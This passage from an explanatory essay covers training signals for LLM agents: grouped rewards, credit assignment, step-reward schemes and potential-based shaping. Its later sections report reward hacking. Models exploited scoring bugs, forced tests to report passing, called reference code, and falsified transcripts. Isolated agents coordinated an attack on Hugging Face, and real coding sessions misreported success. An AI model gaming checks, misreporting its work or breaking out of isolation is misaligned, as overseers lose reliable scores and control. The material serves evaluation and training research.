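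More attempts per task make it more likely that a group will contain both passes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, going from 16 attempts to 64 raises the chance from 15% to 47%. But it takes four times as much compute, and the expected number of successes per attempt stays the same. Larger groups mainly help when the developer has few tasks or particularly wants to solve certain ones.

Walder and Karkhanis instead change what the attempts earn. If c of n attempts succeed, their method gives each success a reward of k/n and each failure

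(k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1)/C(n − 1, k − 1)]

The part in brackets is the chance that k − 1 of the other attempts, picked at random, include a success. A failure brings little penalty when other attempts have succeeded, so training pushes the model less toward a single safe approach. On easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, ordinary training of Gemma2-9B found a solution to only 12% of the training tasks. With k = 8, a refined version of the method found solutions to 84%, and the success rate on new puzzles was 26.7%, compared with 2.0% for ordinary training. But if all n attempts fail, the part in brackets is 0 and the model still learns nothing from the group.

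Prefix Sampling makes more use of tasks that the model solves rarely or almost always. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, aim for groups in which half the attempts succeed, because these contain the most pairs of one success and one failure. A group of eight with four successes has sixteen such pairs, while a group with one success has seven. Their method works as follows:

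1. The model makes eight attempts. The method discards groups with no successes or no failures and trains on the rest as usual.
2. If one or two attempts succeeded, it saves the opening part of a successful attempt. If six or seven succeeded, it saves the opening part of a failed one.
3. The model makes new attempts from the point where the saved part ends. A successful opening gives it a head start, and a failed one gives it mistakes to recover from.
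4. The reward applies only to what the model does after that point. The method adjusts how much it replays to keep the success rate of the new attempts near 50%.

For a coding agent, the method repeats the saved actions in the real environment up to a particular step, which recreates the files and the conversation. The reward still depends only on the final result, so an agent gains no extra reward by splitting its work into smaller steps.

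Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ordinary group training on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, and on the 2025 AIME:

| Model and benchmark | Steps to the ordinary run's best score: ordinary | Steps: Prefix Sampling | Hours: ordinary | Hours: Prefix Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 300 | 170 | 133 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 410 | 290 | 268 | 173 |
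| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 260 | 190 | 45 | 37 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 230 | 140 | 50 | 30 |

For the 32B and 4B models, the step counts mark when Prefix Sampling came within the normal variation of the ordinary run's best score. The gain in speed is clearer than the gain in ability, since the 14B model's best score rose only from 27.4% to 29.5%. Each score averages eight evaluations of one training run, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

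Comparisons with the 4B model suggest that the balance of successes and failures matters as well as the number of mixed groups. Ordinary training took 211 steps to reach its best training score. Always replaying half of the saved attempt cut this to 131 steps. Adjusting the replayed length cut it to 110, even though always replaying half produced more mixed groups. Adjusting the length but replaying only successful openings took 186 steps, so the handicaps on easy tasks contributed much of the improvement.

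Prefix Sampling could not have started training on the HAS puzzles, because a problem without a successful attempt has no successful opening to replay. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to get a training signal when every attempt fails by ranking the failures. They measure how uncertain the model was in the first fifth of each attempt compared with the whole attempt, because failures with more early uncertainty were more common on problems that the model soon solved. Their method penalises those failures more heavily, on the theory that the model can change course more easily there. With 256 attempts per problem, the share solved rose by 10.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 6.6 on the 2025 AIME, or about three and two more problems out of 30. The ranking depends on how the model wrote its attempt, so the training signal is no longer end-to-end.

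Adding easier tasks can give a model successes to learn from without changing the reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. It never succeeded. Methods that estimate the value of each reasoning step didn't help, because they judged a step by whether later attempts succeeded. When the training data included an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes each, the model learned the hard task from the binary reward alone. Adding graphs with only two branches didn't work, because the model often learned to explore two branches and then answer.

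Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that practice on another pattern-matching family prepared their model for HAS, while practice on an equally difficult family about comparing numbers did not. But Prakash and Buvanesh's model succeeded when they mixed all their easier graphs, so a developer may not have to know in advance which graphs will help.

Zhu and Han make hard problems easier by revealing part of a stronger model's solution. On the 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts was 2.2% without help, 34.0% with a quarter of the solution and 85.4% with all of it. Their training method randomly chooses how many steps to reveal, up to a limit for each problem. If at least half the attempts succeed with a smaller number of steps than the limit, that number becomes the new limit. The limit never rises, so the model gradually practices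 more without help.

Training on 128 of these problems raised the model's average score on nine benchmarks from 36.8% to 47.3%, compared with 44.3% after ordinary training on all 2,000. The hints may explain part of the difference, since ordinary training gave the model no access to the stronger model's reasoning. The approach also needs a teacher that can solve the problems, and Zhu and Han's teacher failed on 11 of the 147.

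## Which step gets the credit

A group with both successes and failures gives the training algorithm something to learn from, but it doesn't show which actions caused each result. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and it is separate from the problem of sparse rewards. A model that succeeds in half its attempts gets a useful comparison from nearly every group, but it can still learn slowly because each attempt contains many actions and earns only one reward.

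Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to repair the booking program. Action 17 deletes time-zone data the program needs, the agent never notices, and the clock-change tests fail. The other 39 actions could all be part of a successful repair. If four of the eight attempts in the group succeeded, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so this attempt has an advantage of −1. GRPO applies that −1 to all 40 actions, so training discourages reading the right file as much as deleting the data.

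Over many attempts, most of this misplaced blame cancels. The agent also reads the right file in successful attempts, where the action gets +1, but it deletes the data only in failed ones. Actions with small effects take many more attempts to assess. By the earlier arithmetic, an evaluator would need about 1,560 attempts with an action and as many without it to detect reliably that it lowers the success rate from 55% to 50%. A training algorithm averages the same noisy evidence, though it doesn't run that test.

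Scoring each step could make it quicker to find the action that caused a failure, but it may again let the agent decide what counts as a unit of work. An agent should get no extra credit for reading a file in six steps instead of one. Whether a scheme avoids giving that credit depends on how it combines the step scores.

### Adding up the step scores

Process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models by having each pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Those trained on step labels picked better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of training data. Step scores have worked less well for training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that their advantage is much less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards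 can do better and models may exploit the reward model that scores their steps.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace much of the trouble to a mismatch. People who use step scores to choose a solution usually judge it by its lowest-scoring step. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all the rewards from that step onwards:

credit of step t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

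Here r_t is the judge's score for step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum fails the splitting test because, with γ = 1, a model can raise the reward for a step from 0.9 to 5.4 by writing it as six steps that each score 0.9.

One of their training examples has nine steps. In the first three the model thinks about how to approach the problem, and in the other six it works out the solution:

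| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Summed credit | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |

The judge correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps here. But the whole attempt earns 2.54, and it would have earned 2.71 if the model had stopped after the three thinking steps. Models trained this way learned to stop after the thinking steps. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one model wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never substituted a number.

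Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

### Counting only the worst step

Their alternative, called PURE, credits a step with the lowest score still to come. If w is the worst step of an attempt with n steps,

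credit of step t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

To fit this into existing training programs, PURE replaces each score with a weighted version and then adds up the results as usual:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The steps with the lowest scores get the most weight. As the temperature T approaches 0, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight, and the weighted sum becomes the minimum step score.

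The main experiments used T = 0.1. At that setting, the nine-step attempt's total score is −0.66, close to its lowest score of −0.70, and splitting the first step into six equally good ones barely changes the total. This protection depends on keeping T low, because at T = 1 the same split would raise the total from −0.14 to +0.06.

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model:

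| Training reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Step scores only, with PURE | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| PURE, plus correct final answers on 10% of problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The runs with step scores reached the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark in about 30% as many training steps as the run with final answers alone. The combined reward's average of 53.3 is less convincing, because nearly all of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The combined reward also had the best average on two other base models, by 2 to 3 points, so a small benefit is plausible. All the scores come from the best version saved during each run, which probably makes them somewhat too high.

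Using the lowest step score as the overall score removes the gain from adding good steps, because they cannot raise the minimum. It still favours fewer steps, as does the rule that every step must be correct. A model can also hide a doubtful line in a long step that the judge scores more leniently.

In one version of PURE, the model put whole solutions into a single step. This version subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. Each double line break ended a step, and the model stopped writing them. One such solution to a geometry problem gave the length of a median as √545, when the right answer is 30. Because of the baseline, the reward again depended on the number of steps, much as it did in one of the ScalePRM rewards. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by averaging over a fixed maximum number of tokens instead of the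 model's own steps.

They found no fix within the step scores for the other failure. In every run that used only step scores, the model eventually answered problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The 7B run reached that point around training step 270. The judge scores each step in order, without information about whether anything follows, and a polite remark contains no mathematical error. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, presumably because an empty answer can't match the correct one.

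Even that combination failed when the step scores had twice the weight. Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the correct answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating these solutions as wrong helped little, because the model shifted to kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

### Rewarding changes in progress

A third approach measures how far along the work is and rewards each change in that measure. This can fail if progress is rewarded but setbacks are not penalised. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

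Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theory, gives a numerical example. Each move scores −1, reaching the goal scores 100, and a move forward earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent can earn more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If a move back also subtracts the bonus, the same two moves total 2 − 4 = −2.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. Let Φ(s), called the potential, be any measure of progress in state s. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the developer adds

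F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Without discounting, γ is 1. The terms added over an attempt that passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T are then

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the developer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every attempt, successful or not, the sum is −Φ(s_0). All attempts at a task start from the same state, so each receives the same addition, and their ranking depends only on the outcome. Splitting a step adds another intermediate state, whose potential cancels too.

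With discounting, the added terms still sum to −Φ(s_0), but each extra step reduces the value of the outcome reward for succeeding at the end, so the number of steps matters again.

By the theorem, the added terms don't change which behaviour is best, because they shift the value of every way of behaving in a given state s by the same amount, −Φ(s). Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

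A potential can be built from milestones. In one of their experiments, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential estimated the remaining distance from the number of subgoals reached, and it shortened learning considerably. The agent got early credit for each flag, but it could not gain by collecting flags and stopping, because the credit went back to zero at the end. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains that this is harmless because an agent that receives the added terms makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its first estimates of how good each state is.

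In the failed repair, let the potential be the estimated chance of success. Suppose it rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.6 over the first sixteen actions, drops to 0 when the agent deletes the time-zone data, and stays there. For comparison, suppose a step judge gives each good action +1 and the deletion −1:

| Method | Actions 1 to 16 | Action 17 | Actions 18 to 40 | Total for the attempt | Total if one good action becomes six |
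|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores from the action onwards | 38 falling to 23 | 22 | 23 falling to 1 | 38 | 43 |
| Lowest score from the action onwards | −1 each | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Change in progress | about +0.006 each | −0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The sums in the first row look worse than their effect would be, because training algorithms subtract a baseline before updating the model. Taking the minimum penalizes the sixteen actions before the deletion as much as the deletion, but not the actions after it. Cheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that the earlier steps led the model to the worst one. Only the change in progress distinguishes the deletion, action 17, from every other action.

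That benefit disappears if the developer gives GRPO only the sum of the changes for each attempt. The constant −Φ(s_0) drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean, and all forty actions get −1 again. The algorithm has to credit steps separately to use the progress measure.

### When the agent can influence the progress measure

The guarantee holds even for a poor measure of progress. If an agent writes a confident message and the measure rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the agent gains 0.3 but loses it again by the end of the attempt. But this depends on several details of the scoring.

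The most important condition is that the potential Φ is zero at the end of the attempt. Without this condition, the attempt earns Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), so the agent gains by finishing in a state that looks good. Advani's judges would make a bad final potential because they gave completion scores about 0.3 higher to agents that confidently claimed success. The potential must also be zero when the agent stops early or runs out of time. Otherwise the agent can keep its gains by choosing when to stop.

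A scorer that rewards an agent for each test that starts passing must also deduct credit for each test that stops passing. Otherwise, the agent can keep earning credit by breaking and repairing the same test, much as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles.

The potential added to an agent's reward when it enters a state must equal the potential subtracted when it leaves. A language model that estimates progress may give the same state 0.6 on arrival and 0.5 when asked again before the next step. The terms then no longer cancel, and if the difference is systematic, each extra step adds 0.1 to the total reward. The potential function can still change over time. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the theorem to this case.

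The agent can mislead training even when all the changes in the estimate cancel. Suppose a misleading message at action 10 raises the estimate by 0.3 and an honest test at action 30 lowers it by the same amount. The total is unaffected, but an algorithm that credits each action only with its own change will reinforce the message and discourage the test. A particular algorithm may therefore fail to find the behaviour that the theorem shows is best under the reward.

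### Progress as another model's chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, apply the idea to mathematical reasoning. They measure a step by how much it changes the chance that a second model, the prover, will reach the correct answer from that point. They estimate this chance by having the prover finish the solution many times. They then train a model to predict the change and add its prediction, multiplied by a weight α, to the credit from the final answer.

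Using the trained model as its own prover would add nothing, because a standard algorithm already estimates from outcomes how each step changes that model's chance of success. The prover can also be too strong. A model that can solve the problem from anywhere has about the same chance of success before and after nearly any step. Suppose a step raises the trained model's chance of success from 5% to 10%. A prover that takes the best of four attempts by that model goes from about 19% to 34%, which makes the step much easier to recognise as useful.

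The same experiments show why the reward for a step should be the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success, the model learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the rephrased question, so every such step earned a high reward. Rewarding the change would have given each rephrasing about 0, because rephrasing barely affects the prover's chance of success.

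Progress passes the splitting test when the probabilities are exact. The prover's chance of success ends at 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, so the changes add up to the outcome minus the starting chance. A learned predictor makes errors that may not cancel. Setlur and colleagues also credit each step only with its own change, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not fully cover their method. A step still gets credit if it helps the prover but not the model being trained.

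The experiments used two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Training with the progress reward matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about one-sixth as many reinforcement-learning iterations and ended more than 7 percentage points higher. That comparison leaves out the many completions needed to train the predictor. Part of the gain probably comes from rewarding helpful steps in failed attempts. The best prover for both models was the smaller one before reinforcement learning, so a prover can be useful without being better at solving problems than the model being trained.

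### Whether step labels are necessary

These experiments compare particular methods. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether learning from outcomes must take more data than learning from step rewards. They consider a fixed collection of N attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. The learner looks for a step-reward function whose sums match those totals as closely as possible, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. When it uses them to predict how well a new way of behaving will do, the error is at most of the order of

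H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate step-reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new behaviour takes that action in that state to how often the recorded attempts did.

The proof shows that errors on individual steps can't go undetected in states that many attempts pass through, even though an error of +0.3 on one step and −0.3 on another leaves an attempt's total correct. Different attempts reach and leave such a state by different routes. If the errors before or after it varied much between routes, they would not always cancel, and some totals would be wrong.

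Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, up to polynomial factors in H. This rests on several assumptions:

- The data are fixed in advance, so the learner doesn't explore.
- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true step-reward function is among those under consideration.
- The recorded attempts cover the states and actions that matter.

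The polynomial factors can be large. In this bound, the number of attempts needed grows with H³, which is 64,000 for forty steps, though the number a learner actually needs may differ. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, derives that on a chain of n steps, a verifier needs n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. That is about 6.7 times as many for twenty steps and 10.8 for forty. The two results are compatible because a factor of this size counts as polynomial.

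For language models, coverage is the hardest assumption to meet. Suppose the actions in the recorded attempts were chosen at random from two options at each of forty steps, and the best choice is always the first. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, half the recorded attempts took the right action at each step, so C is 2. If the state contains the whole history, as it does when a model reads everything it has written, only one attempt in 2^40 followed the best path to the end, so C is about a trillion. Jia and colleagues note this problem when they apply their analysis to a method for training language models on preferences.

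When the learner does explore, outcome rewards can be much worse than step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if a moderate amount of data could cover all the behaviours under consideration. But the paper also shows that credit assignment can be hard even in short attempts, by constructing two-step tasks that are easy with step rewards and very hard without them. If the reward function has d parameters, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² with step rewards, but exponentially with d when only the outcome is rewarded.

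The theory also supports rewarding a step for how much it changes the probability of success, rather than for the probability itself. Jia and colleagues prove that when each step is rewarded by the change in any policy's expected reward, maximising the sum of these rewards leads to the same best behaviour as the original task. They also construct a task where rewarding the level of expected reward instead favours behaviour that falls short of the true best by at least a third of the maximum reward.

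### Finding out why an attempt scored 0

Like the training algorithm, an evaluator who records only a 0 for the failed repair can't tell from that score whether the agent misdiagnosed the fault, deleted a file or never managed to start the program. These failures need different fixes, and some can be much more serious than others. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, point out that web benchmarks give 0 both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

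The evaluator can read the log to find out what went wrong without changing the score. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of those benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. On two of the three benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. An evaluator who saw only the failing scores might have blamed all of these failures on weak reasoning.

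Successful attempts can need diagnosis too. In eight cases on one benchmark, the agent had found the reference answer online. A search of the logs from a customer-service benchmark showed that one of the programs used to run the agents contained examples from the benchmark, and Kapoor and colleagues dropped its results from their analysis.

Because this reading doesn't affect the score, a misleading log can waste some of an engineer's time but can't change the ranking of the agents. If a developer trains a model to avoid whatever the log reader flags, however, the diagnosis becomes part of the score, and the log reader is then another step judge.

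A log also records only what happened, and the most conspicuous mistake may not be the one that mattered. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their work succeeded more often, but checking may also be easier on easier tasks. To test whether a step made a single attempt fail, the evaluator can restart the agent from states saved just before and just after that step. If the agent completes the repair in six of ten runs from before action 17 and in none of ten from after it, the deletion very probably made the attempt fail.

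## How the outcome check is attacked

An agent can't raise its score on the ten hidden booking tests by rewriting its log, but it can by getting the tests to pass without repairing the program. An end-to-end score therefore gives the agent a reason to game the outcome check instead of the count of units. The ScalePRM model that appended an easy problem to its solution gamed the check in a similar way, by changing which problem the judge marked.

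Reward hacking is earning a high score by a route that the evaluator did not intend. It doesn't always result from misunderstanding the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, even though their answers to questions showed that they knew users would not want this.

### Where the checks are weak

Most of the known weaknesses belong to one of three classes, which the booking repair can illustrate:

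- The check covers less than the task. If both clock-change tests use the same night in October, a program that handles only that night passes all ten tests.
- The agent can read or alter the check. If the test files sit in the folder where the agent works, it can fit its program to those ten inputs or change the tests.
- The answer lies within reach. If the developers have already published their own repair, the agent can find it and hand it in.

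A copied repair would pass even a perfect check because the program works. The client might be glad to have it, but it doesn't show an evaluator whether the agent can diagnose faults. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cheating from legitimate work by what the user can reasonably expect. For example, consulting a published proof may be fine for an ordinary request but cheating in a job interview.

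All three weaknesses occur in well-known benchmarks. For their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks in detail. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets.

Some of the flaws were gaps in test coverage. KernelBench is a benchmark for writing fast programs that run on graphics processors. It compares each program's output with a reference program's on random inputs. The inputs varied too little, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. One function that such programs often compute returns 0 for every negative number, so a test that used only negative numbers couldn't distinguish a correct program from one that always returns 0. On SWE-bench Verified, earlier researchers had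 found that wrong patches could pass on 5.2% of the tasks, and that insufficient tests had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order. A small share of bad tasks can change the rankings that much, presumably because the leading agents' scores are close.

The agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks with empty replies also exploited a gap in coverage. An evaluator can easily look for such gaps by running an agent that does nothing.

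Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of the jobs. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on security tasks, cites a similar demonstration by researchers at Berkeley, whose agent scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making the testing software report every test as passed.

KernelBench also left correct outputs in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. More often, the answer is on the internet or in a project's version history. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this "solution contamination", meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the real setting.

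### Passing the tests and finishing the job

A check that covers less than the task can overstate an agent's ability even if the agent never cheats. METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 describes an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent never saw the tests, which the projects' developers had written, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR staff reviewed 15 attempts, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

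Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken human developers. None of the four was mergeable as submitted, but with so few cases the true merge rate could be as high as about 50%.

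The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), found a similar rate. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models on 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would raise a rate of 34% to 50%. After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed would not be merged.

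Some rejected patches had only stylistic problems, while others broke other code or failed to fix the reported fault. METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, so the gap may be smaller now. Valid patches rarely failed the tests; in a small sample, this happened for one of 27 tasks.

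If a developer uses such tests as a reward, nothing in the reward gives the model a reason to write documentation or readable code.

### How often agents cheat

Recent studies report very different rates of cheating, partly because they count different things.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Its definition of cheating covers more than beating an outcome check. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using.

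In CheatBench, Phan and colleagues tempt models to cheat. Each task is hard, makes clear that the user expects independent work, and contains a clue that leads to an answer or other forbidden help. Noticing the clue is allowed, but following it counts as cheating even if the attempt fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) searched for cheating in the logs of its own security evaluations, in which models break into simulated systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4.

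Two other figures cover only successful runs. One, cited in *Every Model Cheats*, comes from an audit of Cybench, a set of security challenges. The other, from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), covers tasks that require at least eight hours.

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating, ordinary tasks | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
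| Phan and colleagues | Average over ten kinds of task with planted temptations | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 78% (Grok 4.7) |
| AISI | Security runs with an attempt to cheat | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| *Every Model Cheats* | Successful Cybench runs that cheated | 3.4% (16 of 464) |
| METR | Successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more that involved cheating | At least 16% |

The studies in the first two rows have three models in common. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on the tracker, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports, and 11% on CheatBench. Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and 78%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% and 75%. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two in both studies, but a model's rate varies with the test and with the program used to run it as an agent. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of CheatBench runs with its developer's program and in 96.6% with a general-purpose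 one.

Cheating also happens outside evaluations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them.

### Tasks that nobody can solve

ImpossibleBench, an earlier benchmark, uses inconsistent tests to create tasks with no honest solution, so every pass must be false. Phan and colleagues object that a false pass doesn't always show deception, because an agent may conclude that the assignment is broken, repair the tests and tell the user. They therefore made their own tasks look solvable.

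The wording of a task also affects how often agents cheat. A chess task by another researcher asked agents to beat the best chess programs in the world, which might suggest that using such a program is allowed. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask agents to demonstrate their ability against other players.

Evaluators have also set impossible tasks by mistake. AISI misconfigured one of its security tasks, and the model working on it tried to reach the evaluation's own computers by running code on an outside service. The attempt failed because AISI had secured them.

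A similar mistake by OpenAI led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark, and unintentionally gave some of them tasks that could not be solved. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

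The agents could already produce the expected answer for any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had falsified some parts. A scorer that reads the transcript blocks some ways of getting a false pass, but it also gives agents a reason to tamper with the transcript.

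### When most passes are false

Even a small rate of false passes can ruin a score if honest success is rare. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed honestly, and 3% of the rest pass falsely because they cheat or because a wrong program slips through. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed honestly and about 29 pass falsely, so only about 40% of the passes are real. In general, if h is the honest success rate and f is the rate of false passes among the other attempts,

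real share of passes = h / (h + (1 − h)f)

| Honest success rate | Real share of passes if f = 3% | Real share if f = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 79% | 97% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 6% | 40% |

A check that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be useless for hard ones. If the honest success rate is 2%, f must be below about 0.23% for 90% of passes to be real. The cheating rates above are not values of f, because many attempts to cheat fail or are caught. But the two figures for successful runs loosely fit the pattern, since cheating accounts for a larger share of successes on METR's very long tasks than on Cybench.

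False passes can also reverse a ranking. An agent with an honest success rate of 2% and an f of 3% passes 4.9% of the time, so it ranks above an agent that succeeds honestly 4% of the time and never passes falsely.

### Training on false passes

In training, the danger is greatest on tasks that the model can't yet solve. If no attempt succeeds honestly and 3% pass falsely, 39% of groups of sixteen contain at least one false pass. These groups would otherwise leave the model unchanged, but now they reward only cheating. A single cheat among fifteen failures gets an advantage of about 3.9, the same as a single honest success would get.

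Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe what seems to be a real case. They trained models with GRPO to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, for tasks from KernelBench. The reward was not binary, but an incorrect kernel earned nothing:

reward = 0 if the output is wrong, otherwise 0.3 + (time of the reference program / time of the kernel)

In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often submitted code that called the reference program instead of replacing it. Such a submission gives the right output at about the reference speed, so it would earn a reward of about 1.3. Baronio and colleagues explain that when the model can't write a correct kernel, these submissions are probably the only ones with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation then reinforces them disproportionately.

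Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could write some correct kernels from the start and so had a chance of earning reward without cheating. It still cheated on tasks that combine several operations, writing kernels for the simple ones and leaving the computationally demanding ones to an existing software library. The researchers then gave 0 to any response that used the library's functions for these operations. In the final evaluation, with sixteen tries per task and eight rounds of revision per try, the model found a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks after training, compared with 56% before. The researchers did not test the two remedies separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

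### The same weaknesses under partial credit

Partial credit requires a check for every unit of work, and each check can have the same weaknesses as a check on the final result. The main difference is when a successful attack earns credit.

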